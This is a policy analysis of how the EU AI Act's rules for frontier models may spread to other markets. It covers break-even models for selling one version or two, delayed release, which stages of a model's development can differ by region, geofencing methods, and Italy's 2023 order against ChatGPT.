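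Siegmann and Anderljung treat a lack of substitutes as a reason for companies to stay, since customers will then put up with the costs of compliance. A lack of substitutes also adds to Europe's dependence, which may already make Brussels hesitate to use its full powers. If European businesses can't replace an American model, its developer loses little by making them wait. Bradford's theory focuses more on what companies lose without access to European consumers than on what Europeans lose without the product. Europeans' loss was small when the product was a shampoo or a toy.

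The experts who advised the AI Office still count market size among Europe's sources of leverage, and they are probably right as long as several developers compete for European customers. Caffarra's argument about industrial customers suggests how that leverage could fade. She says bargaining power depends on outside options, and that a factory deeply integrated with one company's model no longer has any.

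### One version or two

A developer that stays has to decide what to sell everywhere else. Siegmann and Anderljung express the choice as an inequality. A single version, meaning the EU-compliant product in every market, is the more profitable choice when

Rₑ − Vₑ > Rₒ − Cₒ − D − I

All the terms refer to business outside the EU or to the cost of keeping two versions:

- Rₑ is revenue outside the EU from the EU-compliant product.
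- Vₑ is the extra cost of following EU rules for customers outside the EU.
- Rₒ is revenue outside the EU from the other product.
- Cₒ is the cost of making that other product comply with the laws of the countries where the company sells it.
- D is the cost of duplication, such as building, testing and maintaining a second version.
- I is the cost of identifying which customers must get which version.

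Moving the terms around makes the trade-off easier to see:

(Rₒ − Rₑ) + Vₑ < Cₒ + D + I

A company sells one EU-compliant version worldwide if following EU rules where no law requires it costs less, in lost sales and extra work, than having a second version. If a second version costs less, the company sells two.

The fixed cost of complying in the EU doesn't affect the choice between one version and two, because a company that stays in the EU pays it once either way. European revenue affects that choice only indirectly. A large European market keeps developers in the EU, but it doesn't make a second version more expensive to build. However, in a world market of a given size, a larger EU market leaves less revenue outside it.

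The cost of following EU rules elsewhere, Vₑ, depends on whether the compliance work grows with the number of customers. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderation, which does grow. Facebook needed more moderators as it gained users, and a 2021 report put their number at between 15,000 and 35,000. Reviewing suspected misuse of an AI model could also require more staff as use grows. Testing a model before release doesn't, because the developer tests it once, however many people use it.

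Most of the AI Act's duties for frontier models resemble the testing. Once a developer has evaluated a model and written the documentation for the EU, it can sell that model in Brazil without repeating the work, and Brazilian customers won't notice any difference. Both terms on the left-hand side are then close to zero, so the developer should sell a single version even if a second would be cheap, because it would gain nothing from the second. The choice becomes difficult only when a rule makes the model worse for customers elsewhere or less profitable to sell to them.

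But if customers abroad see EU compliance as a sign of quality, Rₑ may exceed Rₒ, and the company gains by selling the compliant product everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the EU's CE mark works this way in Australia and New Zealand. They also think AI companies are unusually exposed to criticism from the press and their own staff if they give some customers a lower standard. Such criticism would reduce Rₒ.

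They expected identifying customers to be cheap, because a good-faith check, such as looking at a customer's internet address or limiting a product to certain app stores, would be enough. The cost would rise if regulators punished every mistake, because the company would then have to pay for more accurate checks. Duplication is the largest and most variable cost. It depends on whether the versions diverge early in development, at the data or training, or late, at a setting or filter.

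### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a developer will sell a model for a year. Without European restrictions, the model would bring in $40 billion outside the EU and $7 billion inside it, so the EU would account for about 15% of the total. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that serving customers costs nothing and that Vₑ and Cₒ are zero.

One EU rule bars some of the model's training data. A developer that wants to use the data elsewhere has to train a second model, which costs $1 billion. Another rule forbids a feature, which the developer can switch off for Europeans for $10 million. Both figures include the cost of identifying which customers are European.

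The break-even point is the share of revenue outside the EU that a developer would have to lose for one version and two to be equally profitable. For the training rule, it is the $1 billion cost of a second model divided by $40 billion in non-EU revenue, or 2.5%. If leaving out the data costs the developer less than that, it will sell the European model everywhere. For the feature rule, the break-even point is $10 million divided by $40 billion, or 0.025%. Suppose complying with either rule worldwide would cost 1% of non-EU revenue, or $400 million. The developer would follow the training rule everywhere, because a second model would cost more, but it would switch off the feature only in Europe.

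The developer can also leave the EU. A single version that reduced revenue elsewhere by more than $7 billion, or 17.5%, would cost more than the European market is worth. This large developer would not leave, because it could build a second version for $1 billion. A smaller developer might. If it earned $2 billion outside the EU and $350 million inside, Europe would have the same share of its business, but a second training run would cost almost three times its European revenue.

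| | Training rule (second version costs $1 billion) | Feature rule (second version costs $10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer: $40 billion outside the EU, $7 billion inside | Single version if the loss outside the EU is below 2.5%; otherwise separate versions | Single version below 0.025%; otherwise separate versions |
| Small developer: $2 billion outside the EU, $350 million inside | Single version below 17.5%; otherwise it leaves the EU | Single version below 0.5%; otherwise separate versions |

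The same rule can therefore have a stronger effect abroad through small developers than through large ones. The small developer would accept losing 10% of its foreign revenue to stay in Europe, because it can't afford a second model. The large developer would pay for a second model and give its customers elsewhere the unrestricted one. But a demanding rule is also more likely to drive the small developer out of Europe.

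Real companies would have to adjust these numbers. Serving customers costs money, so losing a dollar of revenue reduces profit by less than a dollar. If computing and other service costs took 40 cents of every dollar of revenue, the large developer's break-even point for the training rule would rise from 2.5% to about 4.2%. The 17.5% would stay the same, because the adjustment affects European and foreign revenue equally. Extra work in serving foreign customers lowers the break-even point. If following the training rule worldwide also required $300 million of human monitoring outside the EU, only $700 million of lost revenue would separate the two options, and the original 2.5% would fall to 1.75%.

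The break-even point also depends on how long a model stays on sale. If the developer replaced the model after six months, it would earn only $20 billion from that model outside the EU, and the break-even point for a second training run would double to 5%. Frequent replacement therefore favours a single version when every new model needs its own second training run. It matters little when engineers can switch off a feature in the same way on each new model.

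A developer that had already trained a separate European model for some other reason would face almost no duplication cost, and the 2.5% would fall close to zero. Food companies that already tailor their products to each country are in a similar position.

### Growing revenue and growing training costs

The break-even point is the cost of a second version divided by revenue outside the EU. If the large developer's non-EU revenue grows from $40 billion to $160 billion while a second training run still costs $1 billion, the break-even point falls from 2.5% to about 0.6%, and even a small disadvantage in the European version justifies separate versions. If the training run's cost rises to $4 billion while revenue stays at $40 billion, the break-even point rises to 10%, and the developer will accept a much worse product to avoid training twice. If both grow fourfold, the break-even point stays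 at 2.5%.

The rising cost of training, often given as the reason nobody will do it twice, should be compared with revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to CNA. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a report that the company spent more on computing in that half-year than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025.

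How much more is unclear, but the accounts give an upper limit. Adding Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million to its revenue gives operating costs of about $17 billion for the half-year. Even if all of that was spent on computing, it would be only 2.3 times the 2025 figure, while revenue was 3.5 times that of 2025. Revenue was therefore growing faster than spending on computing, which points towards separate versions.

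This example covers one company in an exceptional six months, and its computing bill includes serving customers as well as training. A second training run also takes up chips and engineers that could be working on the next model, and a developer in a close race may care more about the lost weeks than about the money. That raises D, perhaps by a lot, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

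### Delay as a temporary exit

In the two-step model, a company either stays in the EU or leaves, but a developer can also keep its existing products there and release a new model later than in the US. Siegmann and Anderljung mention companies that launch elsewhere first and take on the cost of EU compliance afterwards, but they treat this as something that shrinks the European market rather than as a third option. For frontier models, delayed release should be treated as a separate option because it can cost far less than leaving.

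The large developer in the earlier example earns $7 billion a year from Europe and would lose all of it by leaving. If it delays a new model by two months instead, Europeans can keep paying for the old one. Suppose 5% of European revenue in those two months depends on having the new model at once. The delay then costs about $58 million, which is less than 1% of the annual revenue lost by leaving and much less than the $1 billion for a second training run.

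Delaying the EU release works well if the developer only needs time, for example to finish its documentation or to find out how the AI Office interprets a duty. But if a rule forbids the data used to train the model, the model will still break the rule after the delay. Delay then helps only if the developer uses the time to build a European version, expects the rule to change, or will soon have another model to release instead.

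A regulator has less power over a developer that can cheaply delay a release. The Commission can threaten $7 billion of revenue, the full value of the market, but a developer that can avoid the dispute with a delay costing $58 million does not have to put that revenue at risk. The AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw a model, but not to release one. During the delay, European businesses have to work with an older model than their American competitors, and some of them will blame Brussels.

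Delay costs a developer much more if a rival is selling a better model in Europe in the meantime. If half of the developer's European revenue depended on having the latest model, the same two months would cost it about $580 million. Customers who pay by use can switch quickly, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five of them accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned investors that large customers could cut their spending. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the filing also mentioned a switch to cheaper or open-source models. Prospectuses routinely include unlikely risks, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely either outcome is.

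Anthropic's results for 2026 are better evidence. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, then grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to rivals' models comparing well with Anthropic's for a time. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible summer lull, so model quality may explain only part of the slower growth. Still, revenue grew in a quarter when many customers thought another company had the better product. A few weeks' delay in one region might slow a developer's growth somewhat, but the developer would probably keep most of its customers there.

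But repeated delays could drive customers away. If a developer releases a new model every four months and Europe gets each one two months late, Europeans lack its newest model half the time. With the same delay and a new model every two months, they would never have it. Customers can tolerate a single late release, but a business that expects always to be one model behind has a good reason to choose another supplier. Large international companies may object sooner, because they want the same tools in every office, and the developer could lose their business outside Europe as well.

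Much also depends on what competitors do. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a market with few companies favours a single version, because the companies can all adopt the same policy and none falls behind. They cite the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied worldwide. The same reasoning applies to delay. If every leading developer releases late in Europe, customers have no better alternative, and each developer loses almost no business by delaying. The developers don't need an agreement, since each can see what the others are doing. But if a single competitor released in Europe on the first day, the others could lose customers to it by delaying.

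### When the compliant product is not legal everywhere

Like Bradford's theory, the inequality assumes that a company can follow EU law without breaking another country's. Siegmann and Anderljung call this a simplification, and the assumption has become less reliable since 2022.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all its customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. Complying with the AI Act made no difference, because the US government objected to who could use the models, not to how Anthropic had tested or documented them. A separate European version with the same capabilities would not have helped either. An order like this removes revenue from both sides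 of the inequality, so it favours neither one version nor two.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of American limits on dealings with Chinese customers and retaliatory Chinese limits on American models. If both governments impose these limits, an American developer's "worldwide" version will exclude China, whatever the EU requires.

Other laws also affect whether a developer sells one version or two. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of data localisation laws, such as those in China, India and Indonesia, which require companies to store or process data about a country's residents inside that country. These laws don't forbid an EU-compliant model, but they make a company separate some of its operations by country, which lowers the additional cost of a separate European version.

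The assumption is most likely to hold for the duties that the AI Act places on frontier models. Another country is unlikely to forbid a developer to test its model, keep records or protect the weights from theft, and a safety report written for the EU can be useful to other regulators. Other governments may add requirements, but the developer can usually meet them with the same model. Rules about what a model may output or be trained on are more likely to conflict. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects groups of countries with similar interests to try to harmonise their rules, but also expects national rivalry to push those rules apart.

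A conflict between EU and US rules would matter most. American customers accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025. If the United States required something that the EU prohibited, a developer could not sell its EU-compliant model to any American customers. It would have to either sell two versions, whatever the second one cost, or leave the smaller market.

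## Which parts of a frontier model can differ between markets

The cost of a second version depends mostly on how early in development it diverges from the first. The European version of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, diverged very late, so Tesla didn't need a second factory or a different car. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how Tesla responded to a 2018 revision of the European rules on such systems by using a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe, while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

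Two versions of a model can fork late, sharing everything except a changed setting, filter or feature, or fork early, with different data or training. Siegmann and Anderljung's example of an early fork is a rule that requires less biased data. If a model's original data doesn't meet the rule, the developer may have to gather other data and train again. It then has to repeat every later step, because the new model needs its own adjustments, tests and documentation.

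Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) argues that manufacturers save money by running a single production line, whereas software is far more flexible. A frontier model's main training run resembles factory production, but most of what the developer adds afterwards resembles ordinary software.

### Training data and the main run

Developers train a frontier model on a very large collection of text, code, images and other material. During the main training run, thousands of chips adjust the model's weights until it predicts that material well. Each document slightly changes a great many weights, so the developer can't delete one newspaper's contribution afterwards. The sure way to exclude it is to train a model without that newspaper's material.

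Such a run is expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, up to July 2026. They put the costliest run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It also found that staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model. A developer repeating a run wouldn't have to pay its researchers to design it again.

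A developer that trained a second model for Europe would not have to repeat its experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final runs behind its released models, and the rest went on trial runs, artificial training data and other research. Final runs made up 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. These are rough estimates for three companies, but they all suggest that a second final run would cost far less than a second research programme.

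If Anthropic sustained its revenue rate from the first half of 2026 for a year, with 15% coming from the EU, it would earn about $28 billion elsewhere. By the earlier break-even reasoning, a second training run costing $500 million would pay for itself if selling the European model outside the EU would otherwise lose the company more than about 1.8% of that revenue.

Chips may be a bigger obstacle than money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that customers consistently want more computing than it has. In the first half of 2026, the company took in nearly $7 for every dollar of the $2.38 billion it spent on serving customers. At that rate, a second run that took $500 million worth of computing away from customers could cost about $3.4 billion in lost sales and raise the break-even point to about 12%. That estimate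 is probably too high, because Anthropic would rather take the chips from research and accept a later or weaker next model.

Adding material to a trained model is much easier than removing it, so a developer might avoid a full second run by training first on everything EU law allows, saving a copy for Europe, and then training another copy on the disputed material for everyone else. If that material made up a tenth of the total, the extra training might cost about a tenth of a full run. The cost of a complete second run is therefore an upper limit, and the actual cost could be much lower. No leading developer has said that it works this way, and it would still have to adjust, test and secure two models.

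#### Which EU rules apply at this stage

Copyright is the EU rule most likely to force developers to make a separate European version early on. EU law lets companies copy and analyse published works by machine unless the rightsholder has opted out. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and its *Recital 106* extends the duty to models trained outside the EU but sold there. *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, explains that lawmakers didn't want any developer to gain an advantage in Europe by training where the rules are laxer.

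The duty may be weaker than it looks. A recital doesn't bind on its own, so a developer could argue that American law governs copying done in Texas. Under Recital 108, the AI Office should check that a policy exists without going through the training data work by work. If a developer's software missed some opt-outs, the AI Office might never find out, and the developer could go on selling the same model everywhere.

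The public summary of the training content more easily has effects outside Europe, because people elsewhere can read it too, such as an American novelist considering a lawsuit.

Privacy law mostly limits whose data goes into a model, not who may use it. A developer can leave Europeans' chatbot conversations out of the training data, train one model and sell it worldwide, though customers everywhere then get a model that has learned a little less about Europe. Personal data in text from the open web is harder to separate out, and if a regulator found the training unlawful, a filter for European users might not be a sufficient remedy.

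Developers also take some safety measures at this stage. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, counts filtering and cleaning the training data among the ways to reduce risk under the Code of Practice. If a developer removes papers on making viruses more dangerous, the model will offer less information on the subject to users in the United States as well as in Europe, and the developer has little reason to pay for a second model trained on them.

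### Later training

After the main run, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as sample answers, human ratings and practice tasks. This post-training shapes how the model talks, what it refuses and how it approaches a task. A regional version that starts from the finished weights can share the main run with every other version.

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI and G42 were preparing a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates government. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI considered retraining its models for local markets too expensive and used post-training instead.

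On the same day, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) described a pilot in Estonia of a version of ChatGPT for students that includes the local curriculum. The company wants to adapt one global frontier model to many countries. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, adaptation may change the language or tone but not the balance of facts, and OpenAI must tell users when the law has led it to leave something out.

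One of Albergotti's sources said the UAE hoped for a chatbot that would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's limits seem to rule out such a chatbot for consumers, but they may not apply to a version for a government's own use.

These are the clearest documented cases of a frontier model adjusted for one country, and EU law prompted neither. They are good evidence that a developer can make a regional version this way and will do so for a customer that wants one, but weaker evidence that it would do so to satisfy a regulator. No leading developer is publicly known to have repeated the main training run for a single region.

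A developer has to pay to test an adjusted copy as well as to train it, because further training can weaken refusals the model learned earlier. This is manageable with one extra version, but a developer with twenty national versions would have to repeat some of its safety tests twenty times whenever it updated the model.

### Filters, monitors and regional computing

Developers usually run a model alongside filters and monitors. Filters check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Monitors scan many conversations for signs of misuse. A developer can change the settings of either for one country without changing the model's weights. Albergotti reports that OpenAI planned to do this with the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE, where users would get a notice when local law forbids some content.

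The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that companies that sign the Code should use technical safeguards to minimize answers that infringe copyright. They must also forbid infringing use in their terms of service and name a contact for complaints. A developer could run the filter only in Europe and write separate terms for European customers, but it would need a second model to respect opt-outs for Europeans alone. Some copyright rules are therefore easier to confine to Europe than others.

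Regional filters are imperfect. A model may answer the same question differently on different days, and users find wordings that get past its restrictions. This hardly matters if a regulator accepts a reasonable effort, but if it punishes every failure, the developer may have to retrain the model, which costs more than a filter and is harder to limit to one region.

A developer can filter only what runs on computers it controls, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. To give Europeans a technically different version, the developer would have to publish a second set of weights.

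Many developers already sort customers by region because some businesses want their data stored, or the model run, in a particular part of the world. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (February 2025) announced European data storage, and in January 2026 the company let eligible organisations keep the model's processing in Europe as well. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed ten storage regions, at no extra charge for business and education plans.

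Customers using Anthropic's own API can choose where each request is processed, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. For recent models, processing only in the US costs 10% more than letting Anthropic choose the location, and there is no European setting. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that customers could get Claude hosted in Europe through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, and that Microsoft's European option was still to come. Mistral's *Regional inference* also lists a 10% surcharge for processing in either the EU or the US.

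Customers who choose European hosting normally get the same model, run in a different data center. The AI Act's rules for frontier models don't require them to be hosted in Europe, so hosting a model there doesn't make it compliant. But the low price of European hosting suggests that serving customers separately by region adds little to a developer's costs.

Regional hosting can also limit which models and features customers get. Organisations that kept ChatGPT's processing in the UAE could use only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and had no image generation. Both were existing models, and OpenAI hadn't trained a weaker one for the Emirates.

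### Testing, documentation and security

Evaluation and documentation concern the model itself, so a developer that sells the same weights everywhere can do most of this work once. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a new systemic-risk model in the EU or significantly updating an existing one. ALLAI says signatories must also send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks before putting the model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to keep the model's documentation up to date.

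Security is even harder to divide by market. A thief who copies the weights from a server in Iowa gets the same file as one who breaks into a data centre in Frankfurt, so protecting only the European copy is pointless. ALLAI notes that the measures also cover unreleased weights and threats from a company's own staff. A developer that takes these duties seriously has to secure its laboratory long before it decides where to sell the model. Regional hosting adds work because every extra site with a copy needs the same protection.

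How much people outside Europe gain from this depends on how demanding the duties are. CSET thinks the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond what the industry was doing when the Code came out. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) finds the AI Act very procedural and open-ended, which is one reason he doubts it will set a world standard. That is a fair argument about other countries' laws, but companies may apply procedures worldwide more readily than strict limits, because doing so doesn't reduce their foreign sales. If the assessment changes nothing about the model, though, customers abroad gain little from it.

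Some safety work applies only in one market even when the weights are the same everywhere. If a developer blocks detailed biology answers in Europe but not elsewhere, it learns little about the risks of the unfiltered product by testing the filtered one. A developer can also vet customers, watch for misuse and report incidents more thoroughly in one market than in another. Only tests and protections that concern the weights themselves carry over automatically.

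### Features, labels and terms of use

Product features are usually easy to switch off by country, as with image generation in the UAE. Most duties under the Digital Markets Act also apply to product features. A gatekeeper that wants to combine users' data for a feature can ask Europeans for consent or leave the feature out in Europe. Opening a phone to rival assistants takes more engineering, but it doesn't require a different model.

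Labels cost even less. Brookings expected websites to tell visitors everywhere when they were talking to a chatbot, because a notice is too trivial to justify a separate European chatbot. It was less sure about phone apps, since many companies already make those for particular countries. But a company can just as easily show the notice only to Europeans, so its decision will depend more on what customers think of the notice.

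Brookings expected large online platforms to be the hardest to divide between markets, and used LinkedIn as its example. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on a worldwide network of users, so a change to the underlying system affects everyone. This applies less to a chatbot. A chatbot may be trained on data from around the world, but its answer to a user in Brazil doesn't normally depend on what a user in Belgium is doing at the time, so the developer can treat the two differently without breaking up a network.

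Terms of use are the easiest part to change, because a developer only has to rewrite a document to forbid a particular use in Europe or to forbid Europeans to use the model at all. Users may not obey the terms.

| Stage | Main EU duties | What a separate European version needs | How easily it divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and main training run | Respect copyright opt-outs; have a legal basis for using personal data | A second run, or extra training on disputed data for the other version | With difficulty; a full run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars |
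| Later training | Reduce systemic risks, for example by teaching the model to refuse | An adjusted copy with its own tests | At moderate cost |
| Filters and monitors | Limit infringing answers; watch for misuse | Different settings by country | Easily, if the developer runs the model |
| Testing, documentation and security | Evaluate the model, report on it and protect its weights | Nothing separate while the weights are the same | Hardly at all |
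| Features and labels | Limit the combining of personal data; disclose that a chatbot is a machine | A switch or a notice | Easily |
| Terms of use | Forbid infringing uses; name a contact for complaints | Different wording | Very easily |

### One model does not mean one release

An EU decision about a model doesn't necessarily apply everywhere, even if the developer has only one model. Markets that share a model don't always share the safety work on it, and sharing the model, or even the safety work, doesn't give the developer the right to release the model in every market.

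A developer can release the same model, with mostly the same safety work, at different times in different markets. Suppose it tests a model to EU standards, launches it in the United States in March and plans to launch it in Europe in May. If the Commission objects in April, the developer can cancel the European launch and keep selling the model in the US and Brazil, because the Commission's powers to restrict or withdraw a model cover only the EU market. Unlike General Electric's planned merger with Honeywell, a model release can go ahead in one market and not another, unless the developer publishes the weights, which people can then copy across borders.

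A company could also launch the same model everywhere on the same day but monitor misuse closely only in Europe, which would leave customers elsewhere with less protection.

The timing of safety work can also differ between markets. The Code calls for a risk assessment before a model's release in the EU, even if that comes after its release elsewhere. A developer that launches first in the US could therefore finish some of its European safety work after Americans had started using the model. If that work led to a fix in the shared weights, Americans would still benefit, but later. A developer can avoid this delay by completing all its tests before its first launch, but the Code does not require it to.

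If the Commission publicly explained why it considered a model dangerous, governments outside the EU might act on the information and customers there might hesitate. The developer would still be free to disagree and keep selling the model there.

### How much of a frontier model is non-divisible

There is a good case for calling the whole model non-divisible, because the expense and work of a second version add up. A separate training run for Europe uses scarce chips, and the resulting model needs its own post-training, testing, documentation and security. By the time it is ready, the company may be about to replace the original. Even an adjusted copy of the original has to go through many of the same tests, and each country-specific filter adds a possible point of failure. A developer can avoid all this by building a single model that meets the strictest rules.

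Customers may also prefer a single model. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that developers of general-purpose models will want products built on those models to meet certain EU requirements by default. A software company in Toronto with clients in Germany would rather build its product on one model than maintain it on two. If enough customers share this preference, a developer could lose sales by offering separate versions, even if they cost nothing to make.

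The opposing case is that only training is non-divisible. After training, developers can vary a model's tone, content, features and the location of the computers by country, and OpenAI already does much of this. Most customers of an American company may never notice that Europeans have a different filter or one feature fewer. Even training can technically be divided between markets. Doing so is expensive, but the expense is becoming easier to bear for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue has grown faster than its computing costs.

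The evidence on what users get fits the second view better, but that view leaves out the safety work done on the weights that all markets share. European tests and protections can reach customers elsewhere because the developer would gain almost nothing by limiting them to Europe. Rules that make a product less useful or less profitable mostly apply to features, filters and personal data, which developers can handle country by country.

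Copyright and personal data in the training material are the main exceptions. If the EU strictly enforced a ban on training with material that makes models much better, a developer could not comply just by forking the model late in development. By early December 2026, the Commission had not ordered any developer to retrain a frontier model.

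## How a model is kept out of one market, and what happened when governments ordered it

A developer that withholds a model from the EU, or sells a different version there, has to know which customers are in the EU. Geofencing means limiting a product to users in certain places, by technical checks or by contract. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to be cheap if regulators accepted a reasonable effort. Two government orders have since shown that the cost can vary widely. When Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked users in Italy within about a day and left the service running everywhere else. When the United States ordered Anthropic in 2026 to keep foreigners from using two of its models, the company switched them off worldwide.

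### How developers tell where a customer is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the countries where they offer their models, and a company may keep separate lists for its app and its API. OpenAI warns on its list that it may block or suspend accounts that use or offer its services outside the listed countries. Developers enforce these lists with a combination of checks.

The simplest check uses the customer's internet address. Commercial databases match blocks of addresses to countries, so a server can reject a request from Milan before it reaches the model. This costs almost nothing and works even for visitors without an account, but the address may not show where the customer is. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a customer's traffic through a computer somewhere else, and the developer sees only that computer's address. An employee of a Dutch company that routes all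 its traffic through Chicago will appear to be in the United States without intending to. Developers can block known VPN addresses, but many businesses use VPNs for security, so this also shuts out customers the developers want.

Payment details give a provider more evidence of where a customer lives. The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, and so usually the country, which a billing address or tax number can confirm. A French student who connects through an American VPN will probably still pay with a French card. This check doesn't work for free services, and a customer can avoid it by buying access through a friend or a reseller abroad.

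Some developers ask for a phone number when someone opens an account, and send a code to it. The prefix shows the number's country. But people often keep their old number when they move abroad, and some websites rent out foreign numbers.

Apple and Google assign each app store account to a country and let developers choose the countries where an app appears. But removing an app from one country's store doesn't delete it from phones that already have it, and people there may still be able to use the developer's website.

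Each of these checks catches some people who get past the others, so a developer that uses them all can keep out nearly everyone who isn't determined to get in. None of them shows a customer's citizenship, since an Italian living in Boston may well have an American internet address, bank card and phone number.

With large business customers, the developer can also rely on a contract. It knows the company's name and registered office, can forbid use in particular countries, and can end the contract if the customer breaks the terms. The terms can also exclude customers based on who owns them, not just where they are. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic can investigate who owns a business, though an owner could hide behind shell companies.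 It knows much less about someone who signs up with an email address.

### Apps, resold access and downloaded weights

Geofencing works best for a consumer app, because the developer deals with every user directly. Someone in Lyon who gets in through a VPN breaks the developer's terms but usually no EU law. The developer's own legal position depends on whether it was offering the service to people in the EU. Under the GDPR, the company must evidently intend to serve them; a website they can reach isn't enough. A working geofence is good evidence that the company doesn't intend to, though a developer with thousands of subscribers paying with French cards would find that harder to argue.

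When another firm resells access to a model, the developer can't see where the users are. Suppose a Canadian company sells a writing assistant that runs on an American model. Every request reaches the developer from the same data centre in Toronto, including those from customers in Lyon. Only the Canadian company can tell which requests come from Europe, so the developer has to write the restriction into the contract and trust the company to enforce it. If the Canadian company gets the model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud service, the developer is one step further from the users.

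Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, if the Canadian company sells its assistant in the EU, the American developer is normally considered the model's provider, with all the duties that follow. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider. It would then have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen and, for a systemic-risk model, carry out a full risk assessment. Few companies could do that without the developer's help, so a sensible reseller would stay out of the EU. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could assign the responsibility differently.

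Downloadable weights are the hardest to confine. A developer can refuse downloads from European addresses, but anyone elsewhere can copy the file to another site, and the model then runs without any contact with its developer. The developer can still restrict use through the licence. Tencent excludes the EU from its licence for several of its Hunyuan models, and Meta has put European restrictions into licences for some of its Llama models. A large European company with a legal department will probably obey these terms, but a hobbyist may not, and the developer is unlikely to find out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that ignores a clear exclusion and sells a product in Europe built on the weights takes over the provider's duties, so the licence does more to protect the developer from liability than to keep the model out of Europe.

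### Italy and ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order against ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier. ANSA's *Privacy watchdog blocks ChatGPT for illegal data harvesting* (2023) reported that the Garante accused OpenAI of illegally collecting Italians' personal data and failing to inform users. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train the model, and it was investigating a possible data breach.

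The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. This meant stopping the service, because a chatbot can't answer a question without processing it. OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. OpenAI had 20 days to tell the Garante what it was doing to comply, and it offered to cooperate immediately, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2023).

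The Garante set its conditions on 11 April and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet the urgent ones. It published them in a press release, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023):

- OpenAI had to explain on its website how it processed data and what rights people had, in a notice that they could read before signing up.
- It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interests instead.
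- People had to be able to get false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. Those who had never used ChatGPT also had to have an easy way to object to the use of their data.
- Users in Italy had to declare that they were adults. By 31 May OpenAI also had to submit a plan for proper age verification, to take effect by 30 September, which would keep out children under 13 and teenagers without their parents' consent.
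- By 15 May the company had to start an information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

Most of these demands concerned notices, forms and sign-up pages. The Garante had objected to the training itself, but it didn't tell OpenAI to remove Italians' data from its models or retrain them. It asked for a different legal justification for the training and reserved the right to examine that justification later. OpenAI could meet the demands with a late fork, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 17 days after the Garante set them.

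The changes varied in how far they spread beyond Italy. Returning Italian users saw a "welcome back" page with links to the new privacy information, and the Garante had demanded the adult declaration only for people connecting from Italy. The form for objecting to training covered users across the EU, according to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes the form as a way for Europeans to keep their conversations out of the training data. It also lists an opt-out for "everyone", which probably means that Europeans who didn't use ChatGPT could object too. The new information spread furthest, as ANSA (2023) quoted the Garante as saying that OpenAI had made some of it available to people outside Europe.

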